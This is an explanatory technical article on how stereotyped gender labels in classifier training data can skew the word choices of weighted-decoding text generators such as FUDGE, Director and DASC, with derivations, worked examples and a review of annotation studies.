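# How gender-biased labels shape text generated by classifier-guided weighted decoding

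## Attribute labels, classifiers and controlled text generation

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to write text with a chosen property, called an attribute, such as a happy tone, formal English, or a "male" or "female" style. Several methods use a classifier, a second model that learns from labelled examples to recognise the attribute and then steers the language model towards words that fit it. People or other programs assign the labels, which can be systematically wrong. If annotators label sentences as male or female because the content matches a stereotype, the classifier may learn the stereotype, and the generated text may repeat it.

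### Tokens, attributes and labels

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a decoding method uses those probabilities to choose the next token. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026), describes the standard ones. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts going and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws a token at random, often from only the most probable few. None of these methods targets a particular attribute, which requires changing the probabilities or choosing among finished texts.

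An attribute label records which attribute a training example carries. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, built a dialogue model called DASC that controls three attributes of a reply at once: gender style (male, female or neutral), emotion, and whether the reply is a question. Their main corpus, a Chinese collection of almost 358,000 utterances, had no labels for any of these. They identified questions by checking for a question mark. For gender style, they trained a classifier on a dataset that other researchers had released in 2020, then used it to label the whole corpus. In this method, called automatic annotation, a classifier learns from a smaller labelled set, typically one that people have tagged, and then labels a much larger one.

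The gender classifier reached an accuracy of 94.98%, which presumably measures agreement with held-out labels from the 2020 dataset. If so, the figure can't show that the labels are sound, because a classifier that reproduces a stereotype in the labels is scored as correct.

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal weights until the probabilities it gives match the labels. A classifier that steers a generator must also work on unfinished text, because it is applied while the sentence is being generated. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, therefore trained their classifier on every possible beginning of each training text, giving each beginning the label of the whole text. A ten-token sentence labelled "formal" becomes ten training examples, all labelled "formal".

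With gender labels, every word in a sentence tagged "male" therefore counts towards "male", whatever the annotator's reason for the tag. Most irrelevant words have little effect because they appear about equally under all the labels. But "soldier" becomes evidence for "male" if annotators keep tagging soldiers as male. This is a spurious correlation, in which a feature is statistically linked to a label but unrelated to the label's intended meaning.

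### Weighted decoding and its alternatives

At each step of weighted decoding, the system multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's estimate that a text continuing with that token will have the attribute, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. In Yang and Klein's example, the attribute is formality, and "want" and "prefer" are candidates for the third word of a sentence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the language model gives "want" a probability of 0.4 and "prefer" 0.1, while the classifier estimates the chance of a formal sentence at 0.1 after "want" and 0.8 after "prefer". The products are 0.04 and 0.08, so "prefer" goes from a quarter as likely as "want" to twice as likely. A setting called the control strength, written α, determines how much weight the classifier's estimate gets relative to the language model's probability.

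A model can instead learn control codes during training. *CTRL* (2019) describes a language model trained on passages that each began with a code, so that it learned to write differently after different codes. To generate text, the user supplies one of these codes. Yang and Klein point out that CTRL offered 55 codes but required training a large model from scratch.

Reranking changes neither training nor decoding. The model generates several complete candidates, and a classifier picks the one that best shows the attribute. This helps only if at least one candidate is good. Prompting, the most familiar approach, states the request in words and needs no labels or classifier of its own.

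Zhang and colleagues compared most of these on the same conversations. The table gives the share of replies that had the requested gender style, first according to the classifier and then according to two native Chinese speakers who rated replies to 100 contexts.

| Method | Correct according to the classifier | Correct according to human raters |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 68.49% | 80% |
| Reranking of five candidates | 75.46% | 81% |
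| Control codes | 85.32% | 85% |
| Director (weighted decoding) | 95.81% | 87% |
| DASC (weighted decoding) | 95.85% | 88% |

Weighted decoding scores highest in both columns, but by very different margins. The scores in the first column come from the same classifier that labelled the training data, so they measure each method's agreement with that classifier. In the human ratings, DASC scores only eight points higher than the uncontrolled model, partly because the requested style was always that of the real reply in the corpus, which a model can often match by chance. The raters also found the replies of both weighted-decoding systems somewhat less sensible than those of the uncontrolled model.

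Reranking, control codes and weighted decoding all used the same automatic labels in this experiment. A bias in the labels could therefore reach the output through any of these methods, though weighted decoding applies the labels most forcefully. Prompting does not use the labels, but a language model can also learn stereotypes from its ordinary training text.

### From word lists to learned classifiers

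Early weighted decoding used hand-built word features instead of a classifier. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017) presented *Hafez*, a poetry generator with style sliders. The sliders controlled eight features, including whether a word was on a list of curse words, its sentiment score from a dictionary, the square of its length, and whether it alliterated with the previous word. The system multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results to the candidate word's log-probability.

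*What makes a good conversation?*, by See, Roller and colleagues (2019), applies the technique to chatbots and shows its main limitation, that someone has to define the attribute word by word. To make the bot ask more questions, they rewarded words such as "who", "when" and "how". A positive weight could produce "Who? When? How?" as a complete reply, and a negative weight discouraged harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit". When they rewarded rare words to get more specific replies, moderate weights worked but extreme ones produced gibberish. A variant of control codes changed specificity over a narrower range but produced fewer nonsensical replies.

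Formality and gender style have no obvious word lists, so weighted decoding can use a learned classifier to identify them. Yang and Klein wrote that earlier weighted decoding had performed poorly in controlled generation. The classifier in their method, FUDGE, predicts whether the *finished* text will have the attribute, so it can favour a word that makes the attribute more likely to appear later. In a test of completing Shakespearean couplets with the right metre and rhyme, FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned on the task and zero for PPLM, a method that uses a classifier to alter the language model's internal activations. Director, from 2022, built the classifier into the generator as an extra layer, and DASC is a more efficient version of that design.

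Learned classifiers are harder to inspect than the word lists they replaced. Anyone can read a list of curse words and object to an entry, but a classifier learns from labelled data how to score tens of thousands of tokens, and nobody writes those scores down. An association between "soldier" and "male" can go unnoticed until it appears in a reply.

By 2026 weighted decoding had become one of a larger group of related methods. Wang and colleagues describe a category called "classifier-guided decoding", in which the classifier may be a reward model, another pretrained model or an outside service. The boundaries between categories are loose, and they put FUDGE under "heuristic-guided" decoding instead. They also say that decoding research still has significant gaps on bias, privacy and copyright.

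Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) still use the original method in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*. They steer a large language model with two small classifiers, one that rewards engaging headlines and one that penalises clickbait. They label headlines for these classifiers by origin, counting real Reuters headlines as neutral and versions that another language model exaggerated on request as clickbait.

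Much of the newer work replaces the attribute classifier with a reward model, which learns from preference judgments to score responses. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) treats reward-guided decoding as a counterpart, applied during generation, to fine-tuning on human feedback, and notes that training a dedicated reward model takes substantial resources. *SyRuP* (2026) adds a learned reward for each candidate token to the language model's own score, so that the output follows the operator's standing instructions more closely. *FastGuide* (2026) addresses the computation needed for guidance in diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several rounds. Computing the guidance takes up most of the generation time in this setting.

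*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reweights tokens without a classifier. The method compares the model's token probabilities with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone" in the prompt, and lets the user amplify the difference with a slider. On a seven-point scale, each step of the slider raised the intensity that an AI judge perceived by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.32 when the desired number was written into the prompt. The method uses no labels, so a stereotype can come only from the language model's own associations.

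Classifier-based systems vary widely in how often they produce the requested sentiment. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) reran 12 systems on shared data and averaged the results of three classifiers. GeDi, which reweights tokens with a smaller model trained on control codes, produced the requested positive or negative sentiment 91.2% of the time. DExperts, which compares a model of desired text with a model of undesired text, did so 50.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, on a dataset where its developers had reported 95.4%. Some token-reweighting methods were also slow. PPLM took 37 seconds per text, while a prompted Llama 2 took about two and got the sentiment right 90.7% of the time without any examples in the prompt.

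Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems beat general-purpose models. This is little evidence about current systems, because they chose most of theirs from a literature search in September 2023 and the prompted models date from that year too. They used no human raters and did not test gender style. Their more durable result is that classifiers can disagree about how often control succeeds. For the same texts, GeDi's success rate on sentiment was 81% according to one classifier and 97.6% according to another. A control score from a single classifier, like those in the first column of the table above, is therefore somewhat suspect.

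### What a "female" label records

An annotator may tag an utterance "female" for quite different reasons. The speaker may say "I am a woman", or the utterance may contain a marker of the speaker's gender. In some languages this marker can be grammatical. A Frenchwoman who is pleased writes "je suis contente", while a man writes "je suis content". Mandarin has no such agreement, so annotators of a Chinese dataset have to rely on conversational markers, such as forms of address or a mention of a spouse. When Zhang, Wu and Zhu used DASC to generate a frightened reply in male style, the output mentioned "my wife and children". This strongly suggests a male speaker but doesn't state the speaker's gender, since women can also have wives.

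The remaining basis for a gender label is stereotyped content. For example, an annotator may infer that a speaker is a woman because the speaker looks after babies for a living or likes shopping. A label based only on such content is a gender-biased label.

The dataset records each label but not the reason for it, so a classifier can't distinguish these cases. A single utterance can also combine them. "I'm a woman and I work as a nurse" is correctly labeled "female" on any view, but training on it still teaches the classifier to associate nursing with that label. A corpus with flawless labels could therefore produce a stereotyped classifier if most of its nurses are women.

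This complicates the explanation that Zhang, Wu and Zhu gave when raters found stereotyped occupations in DASC's replies. They suspected that the classifier's training data contained gender-biased labels, that the classifier exploited the bias, and that automatic annotation passed it on to the generator. They called this a "potential reason" and did not test it, which leaves open whether biased labels affect generated words in this way and how much of the stereotyping they cause. A skewed but correctly labelled corpus, or the language model's original training text, could have much the same effect. Theory can establish whether a bias in the classifier must alter word choice, and by how much. Studies of annotators can show whether people label by stereotype, and other chatbots trained on the same labels can show whether the pattern recurs. Separating the effect of the labels from the other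 possible causes requires an experiment that changes only the labels. Zhang, Wu and Zhu proposed cleaning the labels, penalising biased tokens during decoding, and fine-tuning on human feedback. These remedies also bear on the question, because cleaning the labels should help only to the extent that they cause the stereotyping.

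## How weighted decoding turns a classifier's bias into word choices

Weighted decoding uses Bayes' rule, so algebra shows exactly how a skewed classifier score changes a word's probability. The effect grows with the control strength. It also depends on whether the system multiplies a token's probability by the classifier's probability or odds, which varies among published methods.

### Deriving the formula

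Let t be the text so far, w a candidate for the next token, and a the desired attribute, such as male gender style. An ordinary language model supplies P(w | t), the probability of w given t. Controlled generation needs P(w | t, a), the probability of w given that the text will also have the attribute. There are two ways to write the probability that w comes next *and* the text has the attribute, and they must be equal:

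P(w | t) · P(a | t, w) = P(a | t) · P(w | t, a)

Dividing both sides by P(a | t) gives Bayes' rule for the next token:

P(w | t, a) = P(w | t) · P(a | t, w) / P(a | t)

The attribute classifier estimates P(a | t, w), the chance that the text has the attribute if w comes next. P(a | t) is the same chance before the model has chosen the next token. It has one value for all candidates, so a system can ignore it and rescale the products to add up to one. With the control strength α as an exponent, this becomes the formula for weighted decoding, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

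P(w | t, a) ∝ P(w | t) · P(a | t, w)^α

The classifier has no influence when α = 0, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule when α = 1. If both models were perfectly accurate, applying this rule at every step would produce the same mix of texts as running the language model many times and keeping only the texts with the attribute.

Yang and Klein keep α = 1 in *FUDGE* because changing it, though trivial, "deviates from our Bayesian factorization". Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) use an exponent above 1 in *GeDi* to push generation harder towards the attribute, and call this a heuristic. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) got their best results in *DIRECTOR* with an exponent of 5 for avoiding toxic replies and 1 for avoiding contradictions.

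It is often easier to compare two candidate tokens, u and v, because everything they have in common cancels:

odds of u against v = [P(u | t) / P(v | t)] × [P(a | t, u) / P(a | t, v)]^α

Weighted decoding chooses each word by combining the language model's preference with the classifier's. If a classifier overestimates the probability of "male" by the same factor for every candidate word, the factor cancels and the output stays the same. A bias changes the output only when it affects some words more than others, as a stereotype about occupations does.

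### How an occupation word acquires a gender score

The simplest classifier counts labelled sentences. Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, define a word's attribute score as the share of sentences containing the word that are labelled with the attribute. If 100 labelled sentences contain "soldier" and annotators tagged 90 of them as male, "soldier" scores 0.9 for male.

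Real classifiers are neural networks, usually trained to minimise a penalty called cross-entropy. Suppose an identical input occurs n times in the training data, k times with the label "male". If the classifier gives "male" a probability of q for that input, the penalty is −k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = k/n. A classifier that fits its training data well therefore reproduces the proportion of labels.

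Neural networks also generalise from one input to another, so a word's score can be far from what its count would suggest. Madhavan and Wadhawan study toxicity, where a classifier can score words such as "gay" and "female" as toxic because they often occur in abusive sentences. They trained seven kinds of classifier on one hate-speech dataset with the same labels. The toxicity score ranged from 0.37 to 1.00 for "gay" and from 0 to 0.44 for "female". The labels create the association, but the choice of classifier greatly affects how strong it is.

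FUDGE trains its classifier on every beginning of a labelled text, so the sentence "I have been a soldier for years", tagged as male, yields three examples that contain "soldier", all labelled "male". When the generator later reaches "I have been a", the classifier evaluates each possible continuation separately, and "I have been a soldier" resembles beginnings that were mostly labelled male.

The association can also spread to words that come before "soldier", because the classifier predicts the label of the finished text. Yang and Klein show this effect in a passage about space. FUDGE wrote "mysterious ship" even though "ship" was not on the list of space words, because the phrase leads easily to "Earth", which was on the list. With biased gender labels, a request for male style could favour "I enlisted" in the same way, before the text names any occupation.

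FUDGE has to run its classifier once for every candidate token, so Yang and Klein consider only the 200 tokens that the language model rates most probable. This limits the bias, because FUDGE can't choose a word outside those 200, however strongly the classifier associates it with men.

Director avoids the repeated runs with an extra output layer that gives every token in the vocabulary its own attribute probability in a single pass. Each training sentence has one label, which Director copies to every token in the sentence. When a sentence labeled "male" continues with "soldier", training raises the male score of "soldier" in that context. The scores of "a" and "for" even out across the labels, but the male score of "soldier" stays high if soldiers rarely appear in sentences labeled "female".

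At each position the data contain a label for only one token, the one that came next. Arora and colleagues therefore tested an optional penalty that pulls the scores of all the other tokens towards 0.5, meaning no evidence either way. The penalty helped on most of their tasks. For example, it raised the share of replies that a separate classifier judged safe from 90.3% to 93.3%. For gender, the penalty should weaken a stereotype somewhat, because it pulls the score of "soldier" towards 0.5 at every position where the corpus has a different word. It would not remove the stereotype, because the labelled occurrences of "soldier" still push its score away from 0.5.

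Director's two output layers share most of the network, and training adjusts the shared part for both tasks at once. Biased labels could therefore also alter P(w | t), which the formula treats as independent of them. When Arora and colleagues froze the language model to prevent any such influence, control became weaker.

DASC, whose replies prompted the suspicion about biased labels, copies the sentence's label to each token as Director does, but calculates the score differently. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers giving its position in an "attribute space". For each attribute, the network turns the text so far into another vector in the same space. To score a token, DASC takes the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The dot product is a logit, the logarithm of the odds, which a standard function converts to a probability.

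Zhang and colleagues introduced this space because they thought Director's penalty was unreasonable. If a happy reply begins "nice to meet you", "glad" would also have been a sensible first word and "sad" would not, yet Director pulls both towards 0.5. In DASC, tokens that lie close together get similar scores, so training on "nice" can also raise the score of "glad". The difference between two tokens' logits is the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two token vectors. Its size is at most the length of the context vector times the length of that difference, so two tokens with almost identical vectors have almost the same logit in any given context.

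A gender label can spread through this space to words that annotators never tagged. If "sergeant" lies near "soldier" and biased labels raise the male score of "soldier", the score of "sergeant" rises too, even if the word is rare in the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' plot of the token vectors, "handsome" appears near "male". They present this as a strength because the space groups words by the attribute they convey and ignores differences such as part of speech. The plot is a two-dimensional projection of a much larger space, so its distances are only approximate. DASC also drops the penalty that pulls scores towards 0.5, which was the only part of Director's training that might have weakened a stereotype.

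GeDi scores each candidate token with a small language model instead of a conventional classifier. The model calculates the token's probability twice, once after a code for the desired attribute and once after a code for its opposite, and Bayes' rule converts the two results into a class probability. If the two classes are equally likely beforehand, a token that is nine times as probable after the "male" code as after the "female" one scores 0.9 for "male". Krause and colleagues point out that anything common to both classes cancels out. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability after either code, so the word gains nothing when the model guides text about another subject. An occupational stereotype does not cancel out, because it is a difference between the classes.

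### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot set to male style has produced "I work as a" and has only three candidates for the next word. The numbers here are invented. The language model alone gives "soldier" and "nurse" a probability of 0.2 each and "teacher" 0.6. The classifier estimates P(male) at 0.9 after "soldier", 0.1 after "nurse" and 0.5 after "teacher".

At α = 1 the products are 0.18, 0.02 and 0.30. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60. At α = 2, squaring the classifier's estimates before multiplying gives products of 0.162, 0.002 and 0.150. The table shows the results, along with those of a variant that adds logits.

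| | soldier | nurse | teacher | Odds of soldier against nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Multiplying by probability, α = 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Multiplying by probability, α = 2 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 81 |
| Adding logits, α = 1 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 81 |

At α = 1, "teacher" keeps its probability because its score of 0.5 equals the average score, weighted by the language model's probabilities. Words that score above this average become more likely, and those below it less likely. Each increase of α by one multiplies the odds of "soldier" against "nurse" by nine. At α = 5, the exponent Arora and colleagues used to reduce toxicity, the odds would reach 59,049 to 1.

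How much of this a user sees depends on the decoding method. If the system samples from the probabilities, "soldier" gradually becomes more common as α rises. Greedy search would produce "teacher" every time until α reached about 1.87, then "soldier" every time. GeDi also filters out the candidates with the lowest classifier scores, as long as the remaining candidates hold a minimum share of the probability. With a minimum of 0.8 and α = 1, this filter could remove "nurse".

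### Adding logits is stronger than multiplying probabilities

Zhang and colleagues derive DASC from the product of probabilities, and then write that such products are usually implemented "with the summation of logits". The two are not equivalent. A language model turns its logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling, so adding a number to a token's logit multiplies its probability by the exponential of that number. The exponential of the classifier's logit is its odds, P/(1 − P). The formula becomes:

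P(w | t, a) ∝ P(w | t) · [P(a | t, w) / (1 − P(a | t, w))]^α

The classifier's odds are 9 for "soldier", 1/9 for "nurse" and 1 for "teacher". Multiplying them by the language model's probabilities and rescaling gives 0.74, 0.01 and 0.25. At α = 1, "soldier" is already 81 times as likely as "nurse", the same ratio that squaring the classifier's probabilities gave, and it has also become more likely than "teacher".

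Multiplying by the classifier's probability P and multiplying by the odds, P/(1 − P), have almost the same effect on words that the classifier considers unlikely to be male, because 1 − P is then close to one. The effects differ much more when P is high. If P rises from 0.9 to 0.99, it increases by only a tenth, but the odds rise from 9 to 99. Multiplying by the probability mainly holds back words with low scores, because a probability can't exceed one, whereas multiplying by the odds can boost a word without limit as the classifier becomes more certain. This difference matters most for the strongest stereotypes, where nearly every example of an occupation has the same label.

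DASC's equation for several attributes averages their logits, but Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that in practice they multiply α by the number of attributes, which cancels the averaging. They report α = 1. If the code follows the equations, the gender logit therefore counts in full even when the model also controls emotion and question type, and DASC works like the last row of the table. FUDGE and Director, as originally published, multiply by probabilities (FUDGE adds their logarithms, which is equivalent). The same α can therefore correspond to quite different strengths in different papers.

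The DASC experiments also used top-p sampling with p = 0.5, which samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least one half. In the example, the language model on its own would always write "teacher", because that word's probability alone reaches one half. Adding the logits would leave "soldier" as the only option. A moderately biased score can therefore replace one occupation with another in every reply to a given context.

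### What changing the control strength can do

Lowering α reduces the effect of the bias, but it also weakens words that legitimately convey the attribute, because the exponent applies to every token's score. At α = 0.5, the first formula would reduce the odds of "soldier" against "nurse" from 9 to 3. If "my wife" is strong evidence of a male speaker, its effect would weaken in the same proportion. Removing the bias toward "soldier" while keeping the effect of "my wife" would require changing the score of "soldier" itself, through better labels or a penalty on specific tokens.

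Attributes also need different control strengths. Zhang and colleagues found that a low α was enough for perfect control over whether a reply was a question, while emotion needed a higher one. They suggest a separate α for each attribute but did not try it. With a separate α for gender, a developer could at least strengthen emotion without also strengthening gender stereotypes.

A very high α can also make text ungrammatical or repetitive. As this exponent grows, the classifier's ranking has more influence on the next word, and the language model's probabilities, which favour natural-sounding text, have less. Reward-based fine-tuning involves a similar trade-off. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) reports an extreme case from a different type of system, in which a short numerical code controls which attributes the generator expresses. Bing and Shao chose the code only to maximise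 classifier scores, without keeping it close to the codes seen in training. The code scored highly, but the generated reviews had the requested attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 42.5% by chance, and many were repetitive or off the subject.

### Letting the strength vary from word to word

A fixed α gives the classifier the same weight when the model is choosing "the" as when it is choosing "soldier". Several methods instead adjust α during generation. One is CAT-PAW, which Lorandi and Belz included in their comparison of controlled-generation systems. It strengthens or weakens control according to how much the language model's token probabilities differ from those typical of the attribute.

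*ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) bases the adjustment on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. At each step, the method takes the language model's most probable candidates and calculates one entropy for the language model's probabilities and another for the classifier's scores. It then raises each set of probabilities to its own exponent, 1 + 1/(1 + entropy). The exponent lies between 1 and 2 and falls as uncertainty rises, so the more certain model has more influence. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite relationship, but the formula is clear.) A constant, λ, further scales the classifier's exponent and serves as the ordinary control strength.

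ECO needs no extra training and works with existing classifiers. Shin and colleagues added it to FUDGE, Director and DASC and tested them on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. For a fair comparison, they tuned λ for each method until its grammar score matched that of the uncontrolled model. ECO then raised the share of replies with the requested emotion from 77.0% to 81.0% for FUDGE, from 79.9% to 82.8% for Director and from 74.7% to 75.7% for DASC. For dialogue acts, such as asking a question or giving an instruction, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 5.4 points.

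The benefit for emotion shrank in larger models. With Director on the same data, it was 2.9 points for a language model with 176 million parameters, 0.4 for one with 1.1 billion and 0.2 for Llama 2 with 7 billion. But on a second dataset, of conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants, Llama 2 gained 2.7 points for emotion alone and 6.2 when the system controlled emotion and dialogue act together. That dataset had no labels for either attribute, so Shin and colleagues labelled it with the same classifiers they used to score the replies. On DailyDialog, three human evaluators also rated ECO more accurate on emotion than ordinary Director, at 3.19 out of 5 compared with 2.82.

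It is unclear how the adjustment works in practice. As printed, the equations convert the candidates' probabilities into a new, flatter distribution before calculating the entropy. For the soldier example, with the flattening set to its neutral value and λ = 1, this gives exponents of 1.48 for the language model and 1.49 for the classifier. The resulting probabilities are 0.32 for "soldier", 0.01 for "nurse" and 0.67 for "teacher". Raising both factors to nearly the same power hardly changes the candidates' ranking, and Shin and colleagues always chose the highest-ranked candidate. Their gains therefore suggest that the code uses unnormalised scores, which would let the exponents differ more.

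Shin and colleagues tested ECO only on emotion and dialogue act, so any effect on gender stereotypes has to be inferred. Two features of the method suggest that it could make stereotypes worse. First, the classifier's exponent is highest when its scores clearly separate the candidate words, as they would if biased labels had trained it to associate soldiers with men and nurses with women. Second, ECO gives the language model less weight where it is less certain, and it is less certain about nouns, including occupations, than about function words. In the smallest model tested, average entropy was 4.81 for nouns and 3.04 for prepositions. However, ECO's better control might let a developer get enough of the desired attribute with a lower λ, which would weaken all of the classifier's influence, including the stereotype.

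### The limits of the algebra

Suppose that biased labels raise the score of "soldier" and leave every other score unchanged. Let s be that score and p the resulting probability of "soldier". Differentiating the first formula gives:

dp/ds = α · p · (1 − p) / s

This is positive whenever α is above zero and the language model gives some probability both to "soldier" and to another word. A score inflated by bias therefore raises the word's probability. In the example, "soldier" would stay at 0.20 if the classifier scored all three occupations at 0.5. Raising only its score to 0.9 lifts it to 0.31 at α = 1, or to 0.69 if the system adds logits. The factor p(1 − p) is small when a word is almost certain or almost impossible. A stereotype therefore has little influence where the context nearly determines the next word, and much more after an open phrase such as "I work as a".

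The formula shifts the output by the same amount when the score of 0.9 comes from a correctly labelled corpus in which nine in ten soldiers are men.

Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, show why correct labels do not prevent this. They split the process into two steps. A text with attribute a has some underlying circumstance z, here the speaker's occupation, and the probability of the text is an average over occupations:

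P(text | a) = sum over z of P(text | a, z) · P(z | a)

The last term is the distribution of occupations among texts with the requested gender, so it carries over any imbalance in the corpus. Hu and Li propose replacing it with P(z), the overall distribution of occupations. In the example, a male speaker would then be a soldier with probability 0.2, the same as any other speaker, and the text would have to express male style in some other way.

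The paper tested the idea on online biographies chosen so that gender predicted a person's occupation group 95% of the time. One group included nurses and dietitians, and the other included surgeons and rappers. A model trained in the ordinary way to write biographies for a given gender chose an occupation from the group associated with that gender 84.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no association. The paper's method reduced this to 62.4%, but the text became less fluent, as measured by its perplexity under a language model, which rose from 17 to 32 (higher is worse). The ordinary model took gender as an input instead of using weighted decoding, but weighted decoding at α = 1 aims at the same distribution, P(text | a), and should inherit the same imbalance.

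Hu and Li also warn that a classifier trained on such data can be biased. When they used one to train their model without the steps that counteract the imbalance, the unwanted association was weaker than in the ordinary model for biographies, at 70.1%, but stronger for customer reviews, at 89.2% compared with 78.7%. The models differed in more than the classifier, so these figures do not isolate the classifier's effect.

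Examining the classifier more closely doesn't reveal where its score came from either. Madhavan and Wadhawan propose a better measure than their count, which is the average change in the classifier's output when a word in each sentence is replaced with plausible alternatives. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a word with only a spurious correlation to the attribute can't score above 0.25. One assumption is that sentences with the attribute contain another word more strongly associated with it. This assumption is reasonable for toxicity, where an insult elsewhere in the sentence usually explains the label. It fails for a gender-biased label that an annotator gave because of the word "soldier". The sentence may contain no other clue, and replacing "soldier" with "nurse" would change the classifier's answer for the same reason it would have changed the annotator's.

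The score of 0.9 is an assumption in the algebra. The algebra can't show whether annotators of real datasets label by stereotype, how often they do, or how far the score of "soldier" would fall if they stopped.

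## Annotation studies: how stereotypes enter gender labels

DASC's gender labels come from a 2020 Chinese dataset whose annotators had no definition of male or female style and used their own judgement. The published descriptions do not show how many of the labels rest on stereotypes. Studies of other texts have found that people who guess an author's gender rely too heavily on stereotypes that are partly true, and that a classifier trained on their guesses repeats their mistakes.

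### The Chinese gender-style dataset

To build the dataset described in *Stylistic Dialogue Generation via Information-Guided Reinforcement Learning Strategy*, Su, Cai and colleagues (2020) collected 200,000 pairs of a message and a reply from Douban, a Chinese social network. Women wrote half of the replies and men wrote the other half. Six professional annotators, three women and three men, judged every reply. Su and colleagues knew of no rigorous guideline for measuring gender in everyday conversation, so they let the annotators go by "their own understanding". Annotators were to choose "female" if a man was very unlikely to say the sentence, "male" if a woman was very unlikely to say it, and "neutral" otherwise.

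A label counted only if at least five of the six agreed. This left 5,184 male and 10,710 female replies, together about 8% of the 200,000. Su and colleagues added 15,000 randomly chosen neutral replies and trained a gender classifier on the combined set. The classifier, based on the language model BERT, was 91.7% accurate, and they then used it to label about 4.5 million more pairs.

| | Male | Female | Neutral |
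|---|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled by people | 5,184 (16.8%) | 10,710 (34.7%) | 15,000 (48.6%) |
| Replies labelled by the classifier | 68,350 (1.49%) | 206,654 (4.51%) | 4,304,708 (94.00%) |

A second paper from the same year, *Prototype-to-Style* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2020), gives a different account of what must be the same dataset, since all the counts match. In this account, the 200,000 pairs were a random sample from four Chinese platforms (Tieba, Zhidao, Douban and Weibo), there were five annotators, and four had to agree. The first paper identifies the large corpus as STC-Sefun, an existing collection of short conversations, while the second describes it as pairs that the researchers had gathered themselves.

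The discrepancy matters because, in the Douban version, the researchers knew each author's gender and could have checked the labels against it. Neither paper reports such a check, the individual votes, or how many replies the researchers dropped because the annotators disagreed.

*Prototype-to-Style* gives a clear example of each gender label. In the male example, the speaker calls himself a gentleman and lets the other person go first. In the female example, the speaker gives her age and says she is a girl. The neutral example is "Are you looking for me?" These labels don't seem biased, but researchers tend to pick clear cases to illustrate a dataset, so the examples may not be representative.

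The instruction's "very unlikely" threshold should have kept out the weaker stereotypes. Plenty of men go shopping, so a careful annotator would label a reply about shopping neutral. Stereotypes about occupations are harder to exclude. Most soldiers are men, so an annotator could reasonably conclude that a reply about life in the barracks is very unlikely to come from a woman. Labeling it "male" would follow the instruction and still be gender-biased. If the dataset is biased, some of that bias may come from the instruction rather than from careless annotators.

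It's also unclear why there are twice as many female labels as male ones. If the Douban account is right, women and men wrote equal numbers of replies. Women may mention their gender more often, or the annotators may have treated male speech as the default and noticed only departures from it.

### Why agreement does not rule out a shared stereotype

Requiring five votes out of six removes most careless mistakes. Suppose each annotator independently gives the same wrong label to a random quarter of the replies. The chance that a given reply gets enough votes for that label to pass is below 0.5%, compared with about 1.6% under the four-out-of-five rule.

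Stereotypes produce correlated mistakes. If all six annotators think that only a man would talk about the army, they all vote "male" and the label passes.

Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, give a real example of a shared mistake. They built an online game in which players guessed the gender and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets each. After cleaning the data, they had 41,989 guesses, and the majority guessed the gender of 84% of the users correctly. One user the majority got wrong was a 16-year-old boy who wrote mostly to female friends and used a lot of hearts. Of the 181 players who saw his tweets, 77% thought he was a girl. At that rate, six randomly chosen players would cast at least five votes for "female" 58% of the time, enough for the wrong label to pass Su and colleagues' test.

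The players had to choose male or female, but Su and colleagues' annotators could choose "neutral", which should have prevented many cases like this one. How many depends on how willing the annotators were to guess, which varies a lot from person to person.

Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, gave nine annotators at a French university social facts about 100 hospital patients, such as occupation, marital status and alcohol use. The researchers had removed all grammatical signs of gender, for instance by writing both the masculine and the feminine word for "nurse". The annotators rated each patient from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning "uncertain". Four mostly stayed neutral, while the other five relied on stereotypes. As a group, the annotators associated manual workers, artisans and business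 owners with men, and homemakers and lower-level employees with women. Most of the nine language models given the same task made similar associations.

This suggests that the make-up of the Chinese panel mattered a great deal. The same annotators judged every reply, so two who refused to guess gender from an occupation would have blocked every label based on occupation alone. If annotators in general split five to four in favour of guessing, as the French participants did, a panel of six has about a 17% chance of including at least five guessers, and a panel of five has about a 26% chance of including at least four. These figures are very rough, because there were only nine students and the patient records contained no writing style to judge. But they are a reason to doubt that stereotyped occupations account for most of the gendered labels in the dataset.

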